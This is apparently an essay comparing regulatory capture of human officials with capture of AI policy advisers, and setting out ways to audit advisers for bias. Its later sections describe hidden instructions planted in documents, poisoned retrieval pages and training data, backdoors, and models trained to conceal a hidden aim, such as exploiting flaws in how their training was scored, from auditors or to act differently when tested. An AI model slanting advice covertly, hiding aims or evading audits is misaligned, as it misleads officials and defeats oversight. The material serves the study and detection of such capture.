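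All six models could argue either side at full strength when asked to, so the differences come from training, which the owner controls. Across all the subjects, 85% of the replies that argued against the user's position didn't mention that the model had a view of its own. But Pradhan and colleagues measured the models' replies, not their effect on readers, and they cite research in which ordinary conversation, with no instruction to persuade, had no detectable effect. The unplanned leanings of today's models may therefore change fewer decisions than the experiments with slanted models suggest.

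Using several suppliers would limit the damage from any one of them. If the 1,000 briefings were split equally between three models and an interested party had slanted only one of the models, about 10 decisions would change instead of 30.

The figure of 30 is only as good as the numbers behind it, and nobody has measured any of them in a government:

| Input | Assumed value | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|
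| Briefings that rely on the adviser | 1,000 | Surveys of how often officials use AI, which don't count policy briefings |
| Rise in the recommendation rate | From 50% to 60% | Experimenters have built models with strong leans, but nobody has measured a captured government adviser |
| Cases in which the advice is decisive | 30% | Laboratory tasks, with rates from about 8% to 33% |

The recommendation rate would be the easiest to study. *Social Policy of Large Language Models* (2026) gives several models the same task, dividing social budgets in Spain and Germany, and keeps the prompt and settings fixed so that differences in the answers can be attributed to the model. The same method could show that one model recommends tax exemptions more often than another, but not what that model would have recommended if nobody had interfered with it.

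The 30% figure for decisive advice is close to a result in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*. Participants judged whether a group of 12 faces looked more happy or more sad, then saw a biased AI system's answer. When it disagreed with them, they changed their answer 32.7% of the time. If we instead use the estimated rates at which people followed wrong advice about aircraft, about 18 decisions would change at the public's rate and about 8 at the cadets' rate.

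None of these tasks is much like reading a briefing. The participants had already chosen an answer before they saw the AI's, whereas an official who knows little about data centres may have no opinion until the briefing arrives. The advice could then determine the decision in well over 30% of cases. It might never change the decision of a minister who has already promised the exemption.

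## How does this compare with the capture of human regulators?

Interested parties influenced officials long before chatbots existed. For example, a minister who promises the data-centre exemption before any briefing arrives may have got the idea from a lobbyist over dinner. Researchers have spent more than 50 years trying to explain how this influence works, and their theories disagree about what the official gets in return. That disagreement matters here because a language model has no use for a campaign donation or a better job.

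### What the official gets in return

In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* that, as a rule, an industry acquires its regulation and is the main beneficiary. The industry gives political parties votes and resources such as campaign money. In return it gets things that only a state can provide, including subsidies, limits on new competitors and fixed prices. People now associate the phrase "regulatory capture" with Stigler, although he never used it in his article, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*.

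Voters put up with this because each of them loses little. By Stigler's figures, quotas on imported oil cost Americans at least $5 billion a year, or about $25 for each of roughly 200 million people. That was too little to justify the hours needed to understand the quotas, let alone fight them. The oil companies stood to gain enough to pay for full-time lobbyists.

Stigler tested the theory on trucks, which were taking short-distance freight from the railways. By the early 1930s every American state limited the size and weight of trucks. Weight limits were stricter where the railways' average haul was short, and looser where farms had more trucks or the roads were better. For four-wheeled trucks, these three factors accounted for half the variation in weight limits between states. In Texas and Louisiana, a truck could carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railway station, but only 7,000 if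 it served two or more and so competed with the trains.

Another test, on when states began to license 11 occupations such as barbers and dentists, gave weaker support, and Stigler admitted that the results were "not robust". A ProMarket essay for the article's fiftieth anniversary praises it but lists overclaiming as its first weakness. That criticism seems fair, because the article offers a general theory of regulation with only one good statistical test to support it.

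If politicians sell their votes, the price is low. *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (Hall and Deardorff, 2006) cites an estimate that farm groups raised their contributions by only $180 during debate on the 1985 farm bill. Lobbyists also spend most of their time with legislators who already agree with them, which makes little sense if they are trying to buy votes or change minds. Hall and Deardorff argue that lobbyists mostly do free work for these allies, supplying research, drafting and political intelligence to offices that are always short of staff.

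Suppose a legislator's aide has 30 hours to prepare amendments and wants to write two, one for the data-centre exemption and one for insulating poor households' homes. Each takes 20 hours, so the aide can finish only one and picks insulation. If a trade association does 16 hours of the work on the exemption, the aide can finish both in 24 hours. The association gets its amendment without changing anyone's opinion. An AI adviser that drafted better amendments for the exemption than against it would have the same effect, and experiments that test whether slanted models change people's minds would not detect it.

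Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole modelled a bargain over information in *The Politics of Government Decision Making* (1991). A legislature regulates a company through an agency. The company knows whether its costs are high or low, but the legislature doesn't. The agency sometimes finds proof, which it can hide but can't forge.

For example, suppose an electricity grid company's costs are either £80 million or £100 million. Unless the legislature has proof that costs are low, it has to allow prices that cover £100 million, or a high-cost company would go out of business. A low-cost company then makes an extra £20 million, so it would spend up to £20 million to stop the agency from revealing proof. The legislature can outbid the company by rewarding the agency for producing proof. The reward can be less than £20 million, because companies can rarely hand over cash, and officials value other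 favours at less than they cost. If £20 million spent on jobs for former officials is worth only £5 million to them, a reward of just over £5 million is enough.

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, think that such mathematical models have limited relevance to the kinds of capture that matter most for policy. But this model does account for the value of an official's silence, and leaving something out is also the easiest way to slant a briefing.

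Capture can happen even when officials want nothing from the industry. In *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, Wagner (2010) points out that American agencies must consider everything people submit on a proposed rule, but nobody has to keep a submission short. A rich industry can send memos, comments, petitions and notices of appeal until the staff give in and public-interest groups no longer have the resources to keep reading. Wagner calls this information capture. It works even on officials who are determined to resist, and it can happen without anyone intending it, though unintended cases would not meet the requirement that capture involve deliberate action.

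In *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, Kwak (2014) asks why American bank regulators so often sided with the banks in the two decades around the crisis of 2007. In 2003, one regulator received more than 2,700 letters about its plans to free national banks from some state laws. Most of the individually written letters opposed the plans, but the regulator kept the core of the plans.

Kwak argues that regulators, like other people, tend to agree with people they see as their own kind, people of higher status and people they know socially. In 2010, officials setting up a new consumer protection bureau visited a large financial company, where an executive introduced himself to someone he thought was one of the officials. The person worked for the company's regulator, but replied, "No, I'm one of you."

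### How good the evidence is

Carpenter and Moss complain that people diagnose capture far too easily. They expect anyone who alleges capture to describe the public interest in a way that critics could prove wrong, and then to show that policy shifted away from that interest and towards the industry's. They also expect evidence that the industry deliberately tried to cause that shift, and that its actions plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

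Many well-known claims fall short of this. In 1892 the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president not to seek the repeal of the law that created the federal railway commission. He argued that as the commission aged it would increasingly take "the business and railroad view of things". Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as evidence that the railways captured the commission, but Carpenter and Moss point out that Olney was only predicting this.

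A century later, the economist Kip Viscusi noticed that large firms no longer asked for changes to the federal limits on cotton dust, and presumed they liked that the rules kept out newcomers. Perhaps they did, but inertia or public support could also explain why the rules survived. Carpenter and Moss think airline regulation comes closer to meeting their standard than any other American case, but even there they find it hard to prove that the airlines caused the policy. Kwak (2016) concedes in *Cultural Capture in Black and White* that the cultural theory has the same problem, because regulatory decisions always have several possible causes.

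In one of the better studies, *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), Jason and Susan Yackee compared almost 1,700 comments on more than 30 American rules with how the rules changed between draft and final version. They found that businesses influenced the final rules, that other commenters did not, and that business influence grew with the share of comments that came from businesses. This shows that the rules moved towards what industry wanted, but not that they moved away from the public interest, since a company may know better than anyone that a draft rule is unworkable.

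Later work suggests that the influence of comments is more limited. Alexander Love studied 854 federal rules and found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text, according to a summary in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026). Agencies often cited comments from well-resourced groups to reject them. Love attributes this to agencies protecting themselves against lawsuits.

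Staff moves between regulators and industry, known as the revolving door, are easy to count. Kwak reports that 148 former employees of financial regulators registered as lobbyists between 2009 and mid-2010, but that count doesn't show whether any of them had done favours while in office.

In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018), Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found that patent examiners granted more patents to the firms that later hired them. The examiners were also more lenient toward other likely employers, which suggests that they wanted jobs, and not just that firms hired examiners who already liked their technology. The patents were of lower quality, as measured by later citations, so this study comes closer than most to showing harm to the public. It doesn't show that the firms offered jobs in exchange for patents.

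Outside influence on legislation is easiest to trace when the text is copied. In *Copy, Paste, Legislate* (2019), USA Today, the Arizona Republic and the Center for Public Integrity used software to compare state bills with model bills written by companies and campaign groups. They found more than 10,000 bills copied almost entirely from these models over eight years, and more than 2,100 of them became law. The matches prove where the wording came from, but not whether a particular law harmed the public, and some of the models came from groups with no commercial stake.

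### What researchers have found in AI policy

Industry influence on AI policy is easier to document than capture. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed experts from government, universities and civil society in early 2024. They showed the experts a list of ways companies can influence policy and asked which ones mattered. Companies' power to set the agenda came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, direct advocacy in 13, influence through academics in ten and control over information in nine.

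Most of the interviewees did not think that American policy on general-purpose AI was already captured. Their main fear was weak regulation or none. Only three discussed using regulation to keep out competitors, which was central to Stigler's theory. The interviewees also named 14 different goals that AI regulation should serve, so they would have struggled to agree on what a captured policy looked like. AI companies have greatly increased their lobbying since the interviews, and the same people might answer differently now.

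*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) reports 249 instances of capture mechanisms in 100 news articles. The researchers drew up a list of 27 mechanisms and recorded which ones appeared in each article, so the total is not a count of captured policies. The list includes bribery and lobbying, but also "hyping technologies" and "playing victim", which a company can do without influencing any official.

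The labels also required a lot of judgement. Two people read each article independently. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles and had none in common for 35, then settled their differences by discussion. The results also depended on which articles were chosen. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the 25 articles drawn from the researchers' own collection but in only 3% of the 75 found through a systematic search. Birhane and colleagues explicitly do not try to measure how much capture occurs, and the total of 249 means little by itself, but their list is useful to anyone investigating a case.

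Tran and colleagues collected 2,664 substantial comments that companies and others submitted to 40 American government consultations about AI, and extracted the sources each comment cited. In comments of equal length, universities, civil society groups, government bodies and trade associations cited between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did. Universities cited about eight times as many research articles as businesses did. Many commenters cited their own organisation's work, but 38 of them accounted for 55% of these self-citations, and only ten of the 38 were businesses.

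Tran and colleagues conclude that public comments alone offer little support for the idea of information capture. That conclusion is too generous to industry if they mean information capture in Wagner's sense, which works through volume, because comparing comments of equal length removes the difference in volume. The researchers also left out supplementary attachments, where an industry might put more material than anyone has time to read. They showed that businesses don't dominate by citing more research, but they did not measure how the comments affected regulators.

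Researchers who suspect that a human regulator has been captured often know that policy favoured the industry but have to guess at the industry's intentions. In the suspected cases of AI capture, the intention is clearer than the effect. Clock Tower X's contract with Israel, for example, states the intention to influence chatbots outright, but nobody has shown that this changed any policy.

### People and models compared

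| | Human official | AI policy adviser |
|---|---|---|
| What the party offers | Jobs, campaign money, free work, status | Nothing to the model; it pays marketers, the vendor or the vendor's staff |
| Cost | Rises with each office | Mostly a single cost, then almost nothing for each extra office |
| Scale | One person's decisions and colleagues | Every office that uses the same model or source |
| Traceability | Meetings, emails, job moves, testimony | Chat logs and old versions, if anyone keeps them |
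| Reversibility | New appointments and habits, often over years | Minutes for a blocked website, much longer for training or a contract |
| Who can resist or report it | The official and any colleague | Officials who notice, and the vendor's staff |

An interested party can't sway an AI model with the prospect of a job, so it has to influence the model through people who do want jobs. Older theories of regulatory capture still apply to those people. A vendor may shade its model's answers to keep a government's contracts, for much the same reason that a patent examiner pleases a future employer. Self-interest therefore still affects policy advice when a government buys an AI adviser, but some of it now belongs to a company that the official may never deal with.

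The difference in cost matters most to a party that wants to influence many offices. Suppose a lobby spends £20,000 a year on its relationship with each office, but could pay £2 million to plant a preference in a model that all of them use. Over one year, the model is cheaper if the lobby wants to influence more than 100 offices, since 100 × £20,000 = £2 million. A lobby that needs only one minister's signature would spend less by lobbying that minister directly.

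A legislature can summon an official, put them under oath and ask whom they met, but it can't do that with a model. Somebody could ask the model why it recommended the exemption, but models give unreliable explanations of their own behaviour, and the threat of a perjury charge would not make them more reliable. Text is also weaker evidence of influence than it used to be. The journalists could trace model bills because legislators copied the wording, whereas a language model can word the same proposal differently for every legislator.

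But an investigator can ask a model the same question again under different conditions. They could rerun a tax briefing without the lobby's web pages to see whether the advice changes, whereas nobody can find out what the bank regulators would have done in 2003 if they had had different friends. This would provide the causal evidence that Carpenter and Moss find so often missing, though only about the advice, not the minister's decision. It also requires someone to have kept the version of the model, the instructions and the sources that the official used.

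Human capture can be very hard to reverse. The board that regulated American airlines did not let in a single new trunk airline between its creation in 1938 and Stigler's article in 1971. But a ministry that finds a biased line in its AI assistant's system prompt can delete the line the same day. AI capture is harder to reverse when the preference came from training, because only the developer can remove it, or when the ministry can't afford to leave the vendor. Fixing the adviser also won't undo decisions that officials have already made on its bad advice.

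Human officials can resist capture. Many people join America's Environmental Protection Agency because they care about the environment, and observers often cite it as an agency that industry hasn't captured. An official who objects to a lobby's demands can also complain to an inspector or a journalist. Developers can train a model to refuse to deceive its users, but an owner who wants slanted advice can train the model to stop refusing. The vendor's engineers are the people most likely to know about the change, and they don't work for the public.

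### The nearest human precedent for each route

| Route into an AI adviser | Closest precedent | Where the comparison fails |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages planted for retrieval | Paying for think-tank reports and friendly press coverage | Officials learn which think tanks to distrust, but a model may never receive the funder's name |
| Instructions hidden in documents | Bribing the clerk who summarises the minister's post | The clerk knows about the bribe and can report it |
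| One-sided or mass-produced submissions | Wagner's information capture | A model doesn't get tired, though its summary may still reward volume |
| Questions that reveal the hoped-for answer | Advisers who flatter the minister | Colleagues usually know who the flatterers are |
| Text that reaches the training data | Kwak's cultural capture | It requires no personal contact and affects every copy of the model |
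| A preference built in by the owner | Laffont and Tirole's agency, which hides what it knows | The legislature can reward or punish only the owner, not the adviser |
| The vendor's contract | Free work from lobbyists | The ministry usually pays, and the work reaches the lobby's opponents as well as its allies |

Something like cultural capture can happen to a model, even though it has no social ties to the industry. The name attached to an argument can change how a model rates the argument, which resembles Kwak's point about status. Kwak cites an experiment in which people offered more money to players with a "star" for doing well in a quiz, although the experimenters had in effect handed out the stars at random. Models can also give weight to a label that tells them little. One difference is that two copies of a model given the same document will usually share the same weakness, whereas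 two regulators may admire different people.

Hidden instructions have the weakest precedent in the capture of human regulators. An official who finds "recommend the exemption" at the top of a lobbyist's letter knows who sent it and can say no, whereas a model may obey it. Theories of regulatory capture are of little help here, because they all assume that the official can tell the contents of a letter from an instruction they are meant to follow.

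An AI vendor's contract resembles lobbyists' free work mainly when the price is close to zero, as with the $1 offers to American agencies. In Hall and Deardorff's theory, lobbyists choose whom to help, and their help is effective because opponents don't get it. An AI assistant helps both aides who want an exemption and aides who want to stop it. Unless it helps the exemption's opponents less well, it distributes help more evenly than lobbyists do.

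### How AI could make capture harder

Most of these theories also imply that cheap analysis could help the public. Stigler wrote that politics would reflect people's weaker preferences better if information cost them less. Suppose the data-centre exemption costs each household £10 a year, and understanding it takes five hours. Someone who values their time at £10 an hour would spend £50 worth of it to save £10. If a chatbot cuts the five hours to 15 minutes, the cost falls to £2.50. But citizens still have to act on what they learn, and Stigler's other condition was a better chance that one person's vote would influence policy, which a chatbot doesn't provide.

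Organisations may gain more than individuals. In Wagner's account, public-interest groups drop out because they lack the resources to read everything. A consumer group with two employees could now have a model search thousands of pages for the claims about jobs and then check those claims itself. The industry can use the same tools to write thousands more pages, but it could already write more than its opponents could read, so the opponents probably have more to gain.

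The same goes for legislators whom no lobby wants to help. If an AI assistant did some of the work, the aide with 30 hours could finish both amendments without the trade association. Independent analysis would also reduce the value of an agency's silence. If a model used public data to narrow the range of the grid company's possible costs from £80–100 million to £80–85 million, the gain from hiding proof of low costs would fall from £20 million to £5 million.

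Public data often won't be enough for that, because a model can't analyse figures that a company refuses to hand over. Control of information was one of the main concerns in Wei and colleagues' interviews. Tran and colleagues cite a survey of 115 former Environmental Protection Agency regulators, who particularly valued comments with data and technical recommendations. Agencies that use AI will still need information from industry, though they may become better at spotting inconsistencies in it.

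An agency that relies less on the industry it regulates will rely more on its AI vendor. For most agencies, this looks like a good exchange. A food-safety regulator would take advice from the product of a company that sells no food, and it could still ask food companies for their views. The exchange is much worse for a ministry that is deciding how to tax data centres or regulate AI, because the vendor is part of the industry affected by the decision.

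Even a captured adviser could leave a government better off than before. Similarly, Carpenter and Moss call regulatory capture strong if the public would be better off without the regulation or with a complete replacement, and weak if the regulation still does more good than harm. Suppose the exemption would really create 4,000 jobs, the lobby claims 10,000, and the ministry has no other estimate. A slanted AI adviser that put the figure at 6,000 would bring the ministry closer to the truth.

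That holds only if officials would otherwise have believed the lobby. Experienced officials know that lobbyists exaggerate, and might have halved the claim to 5,000. If they accepted the adviser's figure of 6,000 because they thought the adviser had no stake in the answer, they would end up further from the truth than if they had discounted the lobby's claim themselves.

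## How could anyone tell that an adviser had been captured?

An official who knew that an AI adviser favoured the data-centre industry could discount its figure of 6,000 jobs, just as they would discount the industry's own claim. A single briefing rarely reveals such a bias, so somebody has to test the adviser systematically. Even a good test shows only that the advice is biased. To call it capture, an investigator also needs evidence that an interested party caused the bias deliberately. That evidence is more likely to come from contracts, emails and change logs than from the model.

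### What each method can reveal

Anyone who can use a model can run a black-box audit, which means asking it questions and reading its answers. A white-box audit requires access to the model's internal workings, and sometimes to its training data.

| Method | What the auditor needs | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paired questions that swap only the interested party | Permission to ask questions | Better treatment of one party than of another in the same position | Topics that nobody thought to test |
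| Comparison across developers | Several companies' models | One model out of line with the rest | Leans that all the models share |
| Comparison across languages | Good translations | Possible influence from one country's media | A model that leans the same way in every language |
| Tracing of cited sources | The passages that the system retrieved | Planted pages, and who paid for them | Pages that the settings kept out |
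| Repeated tests over time | Fixed questions and dated answers | A change after an update or a new instruction | Any lean older than the first test |
| Training-data inspection | The developer's data | Planted text | Preferences hidden in harmless-looking text |
| White-box audit of the model | The model's internals | An aim that its answers don't show | Slanted instructions or sources outside the model |

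Paired questions give the clearest test when they differ only in a name. For example, an auditor could request two briefings on a data centre that would create 400 jobs and cost £20 million a year in lost tax, one naming the assistant's vendor as the owner and the other naming a rival. If the vendor's briefing is more favourable, a better project can't be the reason. Replacing the data centre with a steelworks would be a weaker test, because the two industries differ in ways that may justify favouring one.

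Repeating the same test over time can show when an adviser's answers changed. People noticed that the America.gov chatbot had changed its answer about the 2020 election because they had already published its earlier answer. A ministry could deliberately keep such a record by asking its assistant the same 200 questions every week and saving the answers. If the answers on electricity tax shifted from one week to the next, an investigator would know which week's changes to examine and whom to ask about them.

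The ministry also needs to know that it is still using the model it tested. Banerjee and Aarne recommend checking this regularly with a hash, a short code that is computed from a file and changes if anyone alters the file. If the running model's hash matches that of a reference copy, nobody has swapped the model. But the reference copy could be slanted, and a hash of the model doesn't cover the system prompt, which an operator can rewrite in a minute.

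### How many questions an audit needs

In a paired test, a grader who doesn't know which party is which picks the more favourable of the two answers. If the adviser has no lean, the vendor's version should win 50% of the time. The number of pairs needed to detect a lean is roughly

n = [(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5)]²,

where p is the share of pairs that the vendor would win in the long run. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, which means that an unbiased adviser would fail the test one time in 20. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, which means that the test would catch a real lean of that size four times in five.

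| Vendor's true share of wins | Pairs needed |
|---|---|
| 60% | about 194 |
| 55% | about 780 |
| 52% | about 4,900 |

The pairs have to be properly different from one another, because answers to the same question resemble each other. If an auditor asked 39 questions 20 times each, and answers to the same question had a correlation of 0.2, the 780 results would contain only as much information as about 160 independent ones.

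Choosing the right topic matters more than asking many questions. If a model is biased on one topic in 1,000, then 780 random questions have only a 54% chance of touching that topic at least once (1 − 0.999⁷⁸⁰ = 0.54), and one answer would prove nothing. An auditor who already suspected the electricity tax could write 194 pairs about it, but one using random pairs would need about 194,000 to get that many on the topic.

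An auditor with 50 suspect topics would need 9,700 pairs. But at 5% significance, two or three topics would fail the test by chance even if the adviser had no lean. Tightening the threshold to 0.1% would prevent most of these false alarms but raise the total to about 21,000 pairs. That is far too many for a few officials to read, but software could read them all.

A failed test is also weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose 1,000 departments each test an adviser, and ten of the advisers are captured. The tests would catch eight of the ten, but about 50 of the 990 honest advisers would fail too, so only 14% of the advisers that failed would be captured. Retesting those 58 with fresh questions would raise the share to about 72% among those that failed again. No amount of retesting would separate a captured adviser from one that leans by accident, because the tests detect a lean and not its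 cause.

### What to measure a lean against

An auditor can test an adviser by swapping the names of two parties in the same position, since both should get the same treatment. Most policy questions have no such benchmark. If an adviser recommends tax exemptions in 60% of its briefings, it leans towards industry only if a fair adviser would recommend them less often, and somebody has to decide how often a fair adviser would recommend them.

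An auditor could use other companies' models as the benchmark. Because their rate is also an estimate, detecting a difference between 50% and 60% would take about 390 answers from each model instead of 194 pairs. But models can share a bias, and a model that disagrees with the others may be right. An earlier version of the same adviser is a good benchmark for detecting a sudden change, but it doesn't help if the adviser has always been biased. A panel of experts with no stake comes closest to what "fair" ought to mean, but it is slow, and the experts will disagree about how much a job is worth.

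Developers' tests of political bias mostly avoid the problem by measuring how evenly a model treats the two sides of American politics. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses pairs of opposite requests, such as one for each party's healthcare policy, and checks whether the two answers have similar depth, engagement and evidence. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) asks about each topic in five ways, from charged liberal to charged conservative. It scores the answers for five faults, including presenting opinions as the model's own and leaving out one side.

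| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 1,350 pairs on 150 topics | About 500 questions on 100 topics |
| Idea of a fair answer | Equal help for both sides | OpenAI's own standards, with model answers to illustrate them |
| Main grader | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 thinking |
| Models tested | Six, from five developers | Four, all OpenAI's |
| Result | Gemini 2.5 Pro 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89%, Llama 4 66% | GPT-5 models' bias scores about 30% lower than those of earlier models |
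| Left out | Long conversations and most politics outside the US | Answers that use web search |

Each company uses its own model to grade its models, which looks bad. Anthropic checked its grading by having GPT-5 grade some of the same answers. The two graders agreed on even-handedness 92% of the time, compared with 85% for human graders in a similar exercise. They differed most over Llama 4. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair of answers even though one sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. This disagreement is about what fairness means, so adding a third grader wouldn't settle it.

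A model can also score highly and still behave in ways that most people would call biased. Grok 4 scored 96% a few months after users caught it looking up Elon Musk's opinions, and a later Grok overwhelmingly chose Republicans when Convovo's researchers made it choose. The versions and settings differed, so these results don't contradict each other. Anthropic itself warns that other measures might give quite different results and that there is no agreed definition of political bias.

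OpenAI reports that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT's answers to real users, including those about recipes, homework and computer code, show any sign of political bias. If one answer in 1,000 were about policy, 0.01% of all answers could be as much as 10% of the policy answers. OpenAI acknowledges that the figure partly reflects how rarely people ask slanted political questions.

Neither test is much evidence about a ministry's own assistant. Anthropic ran its Claude models with the system prompt from its public chatbot, and notes that customers who build their own products don't have to follow the same standards of even-handedness. OpenAI left out web search, so its test didn't cover pages planted for an assistant to find. Both companies looked for bias between liberals and conservatives, not for bias towards a vendor's industry. The paired method would work just as well with companies in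 place of parties, and Anthropic has published its code and questions, so an auditor could adapt them quite cheaply.

Both tests came out within four months of the July 2025 order against "woke" AI in government. Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025) reported that it was unclear how companies could comply with that order, and Fortune (2025) linked Anthropic's announcement to the administration's campaign. Anthropic had reported on political bias in its models since February of that year, so its work on the subject predates the order. Still, when a customer demands neutrality without defining it, suppliers have good reason to publish a definition they already meet.

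### Audits of models with something to hide

Researchers can test how well auditing works by hiding something in a model and asking other people to find it. In 2025 Anthropic gave a model a hidden aim, to exploit flaws in the way its training was scored, and trained it further to conceal that aim. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four auditing teams found it. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, the successful teams had the model's weights (the numbers inside it) and its training data, while the team that failed could only ask the model questions. This matters for governments because most outside auditors can also only ask questions.

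That result is suggestive, but one failed team is very little evidence, since it might have failed with full access too. The successful teams also had both the weights and the data, so the result doesn't show which helped more.

Sheshadri and colleagues then built a much larger test that replaces the human teams with software. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours that it doesn't admit to when asked. Several of these behaviours resemble capture, including subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, promoting itself when summarising information, and expressing scepticism about AI regulation when specific legislation comes up. An investigating agent, based on the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and succeeded if any of its ten guesses about the hidden behaviour was right.

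| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing tool | 30.9% |
| A tool that alters the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |
| A helper model that writes the start of many answers for the model to continue | 51.6% |
| A helper model that gets the model to write the user's side of conversations | 53.2% |
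| A helper model that gets the model to continue plain text | 58.0% |

The three best tools count as black-box because they don't look inside the model, but they require control over how the software feeds text to it, which an official with a chat window doesn't have. Their success therefore doesn't necessarily contradict the 2025 exercise, in which asking questions wasn't enough. The human teams may also have been helped by searching the training data, which none of the agents' tools did.

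The model that dislikes AI regulation is the most instructive for a ministry, because a vendor that lobbies against AI laws might want such a model. On one version, the agent found the behaviour in one of 16 attempts using ordinary chat alone, and in 15 using the best tools. One of the less effective tools, which lists the concepts active inside the model, still raised the total to eight. It showed concepts related to AI governance, which prompted the agent to ask about AI policy and find the behaviour through ordinary questions.

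These rates are probably too optimistic for a real audit. That version belonged to the group that was easiest to audit, in which the average success rate across tools was 51.3%. In the hardest group it was 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points. The agent also got ten guesses, which a separate model checked against the right answer. A real auditor with ten suspicions can't look up which one is right. And because all 56 models had a hidden behavior, the test can't measure how often the agent would wrongly flag a model without one. However, Haiku 4.5 is well behind today's best models, and a stronger agent might do much better.

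The way researchers build such test models also affects which tools look good. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, re-examined 80 models that other researchers had trained to follow a hidden rule, such as when to buy a car. The training had damaged the models, which scored 86% as high as the original model on conversation and produced written reasoning that was easy to tell apart from the original's. Wang and colleagues retrained them on the same rules with a gentler method, which repaired much of the damage. One white-box tool then improved most on the models whose general abilities had recovered most, so a poor result for a white-box tool may partly reflect a broken test model. Test models can also make a tool look better than it is, since some training methods leave obvious traces inside a model that a careful attacker might avoid.

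Narrow loyalties can escape black-box audits, as *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* reports.

### Inside the model and its training data

Planted text is hard to find in training data because the datasets are so large. Banerjee and Aarne consider a model trained on 100 trillion tokens. Souly's team needed 250 documents, or about 287,000 tokens, for their gibberish backdoor. If a filter caught 99.9% of planted text, an attacker could get the same amount through by planting 1,000 times as much, or 287 million tokens. That would still be less than 0.0003% of the 100 trillion tokens. The filter would also remove a lot of legitimate text.

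The example fits a backdoor better than a slant on tax policy, which would probably take much more text. The slant would also be easier to search for, because an auditor could pull out all the text about data centres and tax and check who wrote it. Banerjee and Aarne list this kind of targeted search as an open problem, but think it is more tractable than filtering out all poisoned data.

Tools for reading a model's internals have improved quickly. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes training one model to put another model's internal activity into words, and a third to reconstruct the activity from that description. If the reconstruction is close, the description must have carried information about the activity. Auditing agents with this tool investigated a deliberately misaligned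 model better than agents without it, and could succeed without access to the model's training data. That would help outside auditors, who seldom get such data. But the training rewards accurate reconstruction rather than truthful description, so a fluent explanation can still be wrong.

The same method showed that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes believed it was being evaluated without saying so. This is a problem for every kind of questioning, because a model that recognises a test could give its fairest answers only during tests. Anthropic tried to make the scenarios in its newer version of Petri more realistic for this reason, according to its *Alignment Science Blog*. A ministry that has kept its officials' past prompts has a better source of realistic questions.

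A simpler method may suit governments that use open models. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) compares each neuron (a small unit inside the model) with the same neuron before the model was tuned further, and reports that this helps an auditor find hidden behaviours. Switzerland's GovGPT runs on a version of LLaMA, which anyone can obtain from Meta, so an auditor could compare the contractor's model with Meta's and look only at what had changed. This would miss anything already in Meta's version, and nobody outside OpenAI could do it with ChatGPT.

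*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), published on 3 December, is Anthropic's latest assessment of these tools. It reports that turning internal activity into text is proving workable, and that Anthropic already uses monitors based on such tools. But the company's interpretability team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. An outside auditor should not expect to do better, because Anthropic has the weights, the data and the people who built the tools.

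The update also gives a reason not to rely on black-box methods. Lindsey explains that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Users discovered that Grok 4 was searching for Musk's posts because it displayed the searches, but a model that had absorbed its owner's views and didn't need to search would have no searches to display.

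### Why capture is easier to look for than other faults

Capture always has a beneficiary. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* says this gives defenders a place to start, because they can test a model for loyalty to particular actors. For the electricity tax, those actors might be the assistant's vendor, the contractor that runs it, a dozen data-centre companies, two or three trade associations and a few states that host the industry. Testing 20 names with 194 pairs each would take 3,880 pairs, which is far more manageable than searching every topic a model might discuss.

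The list is short only if the auditor knows who gains. A grid company that wanted more customers, or an investment fund that owned land near a substation, might not occur to anyone. Asking the officials who work on the tax would help, since they know which companies keep calling them.

Defenders can also compare models from companies that have no reason to share a preference. Banerjee and Aarne suggest that governments buy from several developers and have staff use the models to check each other's work. An interested party would then have to influence every developer or accept that the model it captured will stand out. On the electricity tax, even a developer that rents its computers and owns no data centres might share the big vendors' interest, so the auditor would want at least one model from outside the industry, perhaps a university's.

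### Who should do the auditing?

The American government has its own evaluators, and they have good reason to test well for most kinds of capture. The Foundation for American Innovation accepts that the executive branch wants to catch a model that favours its developer or a foreign state, but it worries about a model that favours the executive branch itself. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the National Security Agency and agencies' own testers all ultimately answer to the president, and nobody in that chain of command gains by finding that the government's chatbots favour the administration.

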